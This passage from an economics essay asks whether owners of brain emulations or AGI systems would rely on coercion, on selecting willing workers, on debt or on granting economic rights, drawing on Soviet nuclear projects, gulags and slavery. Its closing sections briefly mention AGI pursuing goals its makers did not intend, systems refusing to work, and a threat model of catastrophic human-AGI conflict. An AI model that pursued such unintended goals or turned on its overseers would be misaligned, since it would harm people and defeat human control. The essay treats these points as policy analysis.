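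The Soviet bomb was also late, despite the scientists' fear. A decree of June 1946 required a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948, but the test took place on 29 August 1949, almost twenty months late. The designers had copied the American bomb from stolen information. Peierls points out that the crash programme took about four years, roughly as long as the American project, whose scientists were free to leave. Four years was still impressive for a country devastated by war, but we can't tell how much of the speed came from fear.

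The hydrogen bomb is better evidence for Caplan. Soviet physicists designed it without useful help from spies, using a different principle from the American one, and tested it in August 1953. Frightened people can evidently do original work, at least if they also believe in the work and live comfortably.

Beria couldn't judge the bomb scientists' work himself. When a scientist showed him some plutonium, he asked how he could know what it was. The scientist told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it up. But he could see whether a bomb exploded. Designing a bomb is complex work with an unusually clear result, and an owner who wants good legal advice or a better pump can rarely judge the result so easily.

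The same project used prisoners to mine uranium and construct buildings. Peierls quotes Holloway as saying that very few of the prisoners in the Central Asian mines went free, even after completing their sentences. So Beria used something close to full control for mining and something closer to mixed control for physics, as Hanson would expect. But scarcity might explain the difference equally well, because Beria could replace a miner much more easily than he could replace Khariton. If scientists could be copied, they would no longer be scarce and would lose one of their main protections.

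Caplan could have chosen a harsher example, the *sharashki*, which were laboratories staffed by imprisoned scientists and engineers. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the authorities threatened prisoners who were slow to produce results with transfer to worse camps. David-Fox (2016) writes in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* that the secret police even arrested geologists for their useful skills, under the illusion that forced labour cost nothing. But the laboratories also motivated prisoners with hope. Those who developed aircraft engines in Kazan, for example, could hope that success would win their release, which is a concession in Barzel's sense.

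Ordinary Soviet camps were unproductive. Caplan says this was because their main aim was to crush enemies. *Life in the Gulag* gives another explanation, which is that camp managers had to meet output quotas but didn't own the prisoners and could replace the dead at almost no cost. A planter, by contrast, lost a slave's sale price if he worked the slave to death. An owner who can replace an emulation for \$5 is closer to the camp manager's position, so the planter's reason for restraint may not apply.

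The camps could also be useful to the state without producing much. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) models imprisonment as a threat that let the state pay lower wages to everyone outside. By the same logic, an owner might mistreat a few copies in public so that the others would accept less.

### Choosing a mind that wants the work

Owners can use pain or reward to get work from someone who would rather be doing something else. An owner might need neither if he could find and copy someone who wanted to do the work. On Econlib (2016), Caplan suggested that owners would choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He later explained on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends nothing on frightening them, and that planters sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason. Thomas Auld sent the young Frederick Douglass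 to one, without lasting success.

If owners could do this, Caplan's terror would mostly be unnecessary, and so would the rewards that Hanson expects. Suppose the ablest engineer produces \$100 a year but costs \$30 in rewards or policing, while a willing engineer produces \$90 and costs nothing to motivate. If finding the willing one costs $S$, and the owner runs $N$ copies for a year, he prefers her when

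$$90-\frac{S}{N}>100-30$$

A \$1 million search is worthwhile when there are more than 50,000 copies, even if they work for only a year. A planter had to buy each slave separately and could not have spread the cost of a search this way.

Hanson doubts that docility is worth looking for. Psychologists class it with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, agreeableness and less openness to new ideas. Of these traits, he thinks only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs. In *Imagine A Mars Boom*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares the first emulations to workers who volunteer for a one-way trip to Mars, and argues that the best candidates wouldn't go if they expected to be slaves. A reader added that docile people are less likely to offer useful criticism. A docile engineer might spend a week on a hopeless repair because her owner told her to.

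These are good objections to copying obedient people, but a person can love her work without being obedient, as Kapitsa did. The owner's problem is then that she may love work he doesn't want done. The engineer who spent two hours on a pump that might never fail could have done it because she loved pumps, when her owner only needed the old one running by Friday.

Whether her willingness involves a concession depends on how she would respond if the owner became stricter. Suppose he lets her choose which problems to work on. If she would slow down when assigned dull ones, the choice is a concession he makes to get better work. If she would work just as well on anything, he gives up nothing useful to him, because he has selected a worker whose wants don't conflict with his, unlike those of the slaves in Barzel's account.

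None of this shows whether he treats her well. If someone looks for a worker who won't complain, her silence isn't evidence that she has nothing to complain about.

The copy's willingness might not last, either. The person whose brain the owner scanned may have loved a job that paid well, earned her a reputation and let her go home in the evening. The copy would start with the same enthusiasm but have none of these things to sustain it. Carnegie Quarterly reports that some Soviet scientists left the nuclear project after Stalin died. The work itself can also change a willing worker's mind. Kurchatov had been as willing as anyone and stayed on the project, but after seeing the effects of a hydrogen bomb test in 1955 he told a friend that the weapon must never be used.

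An owner who didn't want to keep resetting a worker to her first enthusiastic week could run candidates for ten years of experienced time and copy only those who were still keen. That would be much better evidence than an interview, where anyone who wanted to be copied would have reason to seem tireless. But ten happy years on varied problems wouldn't show how a worker would feel after ten years of identical ones.

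### Debt instead of ownership

Barzel's imaginary owner, who could enforce work at no cost, got no more from a slave than a lender would get from an equally indebted free person. An owner who could measure effort perfectly would be in nearly the same position, so Hanson's remark about debt is stronger than he claimed. The owner of the emulation who yields \$70 a year could free her in return for a debt of \$687, her full value, and collect the same \$70 a year, as long as he could still see whether she was working as hard as she could.

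He might even prefer to. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that when emulations earn barely more than they cost to run, even a slight preference among customers for free labour would outweigh the profit from owning them. With the earlier figures of \$1,000 a year in running costs and \$1 of surplus, customers willing to pay 0.2% more for a free emulation's work would pay about \$2 more a year, twice the profit from owning her.

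Her days would be the same as before, so perfect inspection could remove the reason to own a mind without improving that mind's life, at least until she had paid off the debt.

The equivalence is less exact when her future earnings are uncertain. Suppose she earns \$100 above her running costs in a good year and \$40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. An owner takes everything, which averages \$70. A lender who is due \$70 a year and forgives what she can't pay collects \$70 in good years and \$40 in bad ones, an average of \$55. To match the owner, he has to demand \$100 every year or carry the shortfalls forward, and either would take the \$30 she could otherwise have kept in a good year.

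Debt would also rule out Hanson's option for poor emulations, which is to run more slowly. At 8% interest, an unpaid debt doubles in about nine years, which an emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would experience as a little over three days.

A lender would want security, and her most valuable asset is herself. If she pledged her saved state, one missed payment could make her a slave again. Hanson notes that people have sometimes become slaves as collateral for a loan or by failing to repay one, and that most slaves today are in debt bondage. The lender would probably also want to control whether she copied herself, since it might be unclear which copy owed the money. Control over both her saved state and her copying would give him much of what made ownership valuable.

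The law also limits how far debt can replace ownership. An emulation can't owe money unless the law lets her make contracts, and Caplan expects the law not to treat emulations as human. If it did, it would probably give them the protections that human debtors have. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, and courts in most countries won't force a debtor to work for a creditor. A lender would then collect less than an owner, so the owner would have a reason to keep his title. A lender could collect as much as an owner only if the law let an emulation owe money but gave her hardly any way out of the debt.

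### Economic rights for AI systems

In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want lawmakers to grant economic rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of waiting for owners to concede them. AGI here means systems that companies train to do the work humans do, rather than emulations of particular people. Salib and Goldstein propose that these systems should be able to own property, make contracts and have basic legal protection against harm.

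Salib and Goldstein's argument comes from the economics of unfree labour. Workers who can't keep what they produce have little reason to work hard or to invent anything. They also can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful, and they are hard to hold legally accountable. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%, and another that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. The Russian comparison is much closer to their subject, because East German workers weren't slaves and central planning would have lowered their productivity even if they had been free to change jobs.

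Salib and Goldstein accept that unfree labour was often immensely profitable for owners. They argue that everyone else lost more, which gives a legislature a reason to act but doesn't show that an owner would gain by conceding anything. They suppose, for example, that AI systems with rights might end up consuming half of all resources. Humans would still have more once faster growth had made the economy over twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If rights raised annual growth from 3% to 5% (invented figures), that would take about 36 years. A company that gave up its claim on its own systems today would bear the cost immediately and share the benefit with everyone.

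They doubt that surveillance and punishment could replace these rights, partly because they expect both to be harder and more expensive with AGI than with humans. But inspection and backups could make both cheaper for emulations. Their argument about information is stronger. An owner who can see exactly how hard an engineer works may still not know that she would be worth more in another job, and if he keeps the difference, she has little reason to find out.

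A company might also avoid the problem by changing what its systems want. Salib and Goldstein say that the owner of a system that refused to work would delete it and train a more compliant one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats giving an AI property rights as a way to set its reward function, the measure of success that it learns to pursue. On that view, giving a system a share of the profits means training it to value them. An emulation already has wants from a human life, so her owner can choose among people but can't so easily set their aims. Training is also unreliable. Salib and Goldstein expect AGI to have some goals that its makers didn't intend, and to that extent its owner would face Barzel's problem again.

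Such goals might give an owner a reason to make concessions that is unrelated to effort. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) warn that conflicting goals could lead humans and AGI into catastrophic violence, and argue that trade would give both sides more to gain from peace. Slaveholders in Baltimore promised freedom partly because they feared that slaves would run away, and a company that feared its own AI systems might bargain for a similar reason.

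The most direct objection to their proposal is that it would discourage investment. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that an AI system's creator should own it, because a company that won't receive the benefits will spend less on developing it. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies could receive a share of what their creations earn. That would be a version of Hanson's debt package, with the developer as the lender. The size of the share would matter a great deal, because a developer who took 95% would be well paid for the investment but would leave the system only five cents of each extra dollar it earned.
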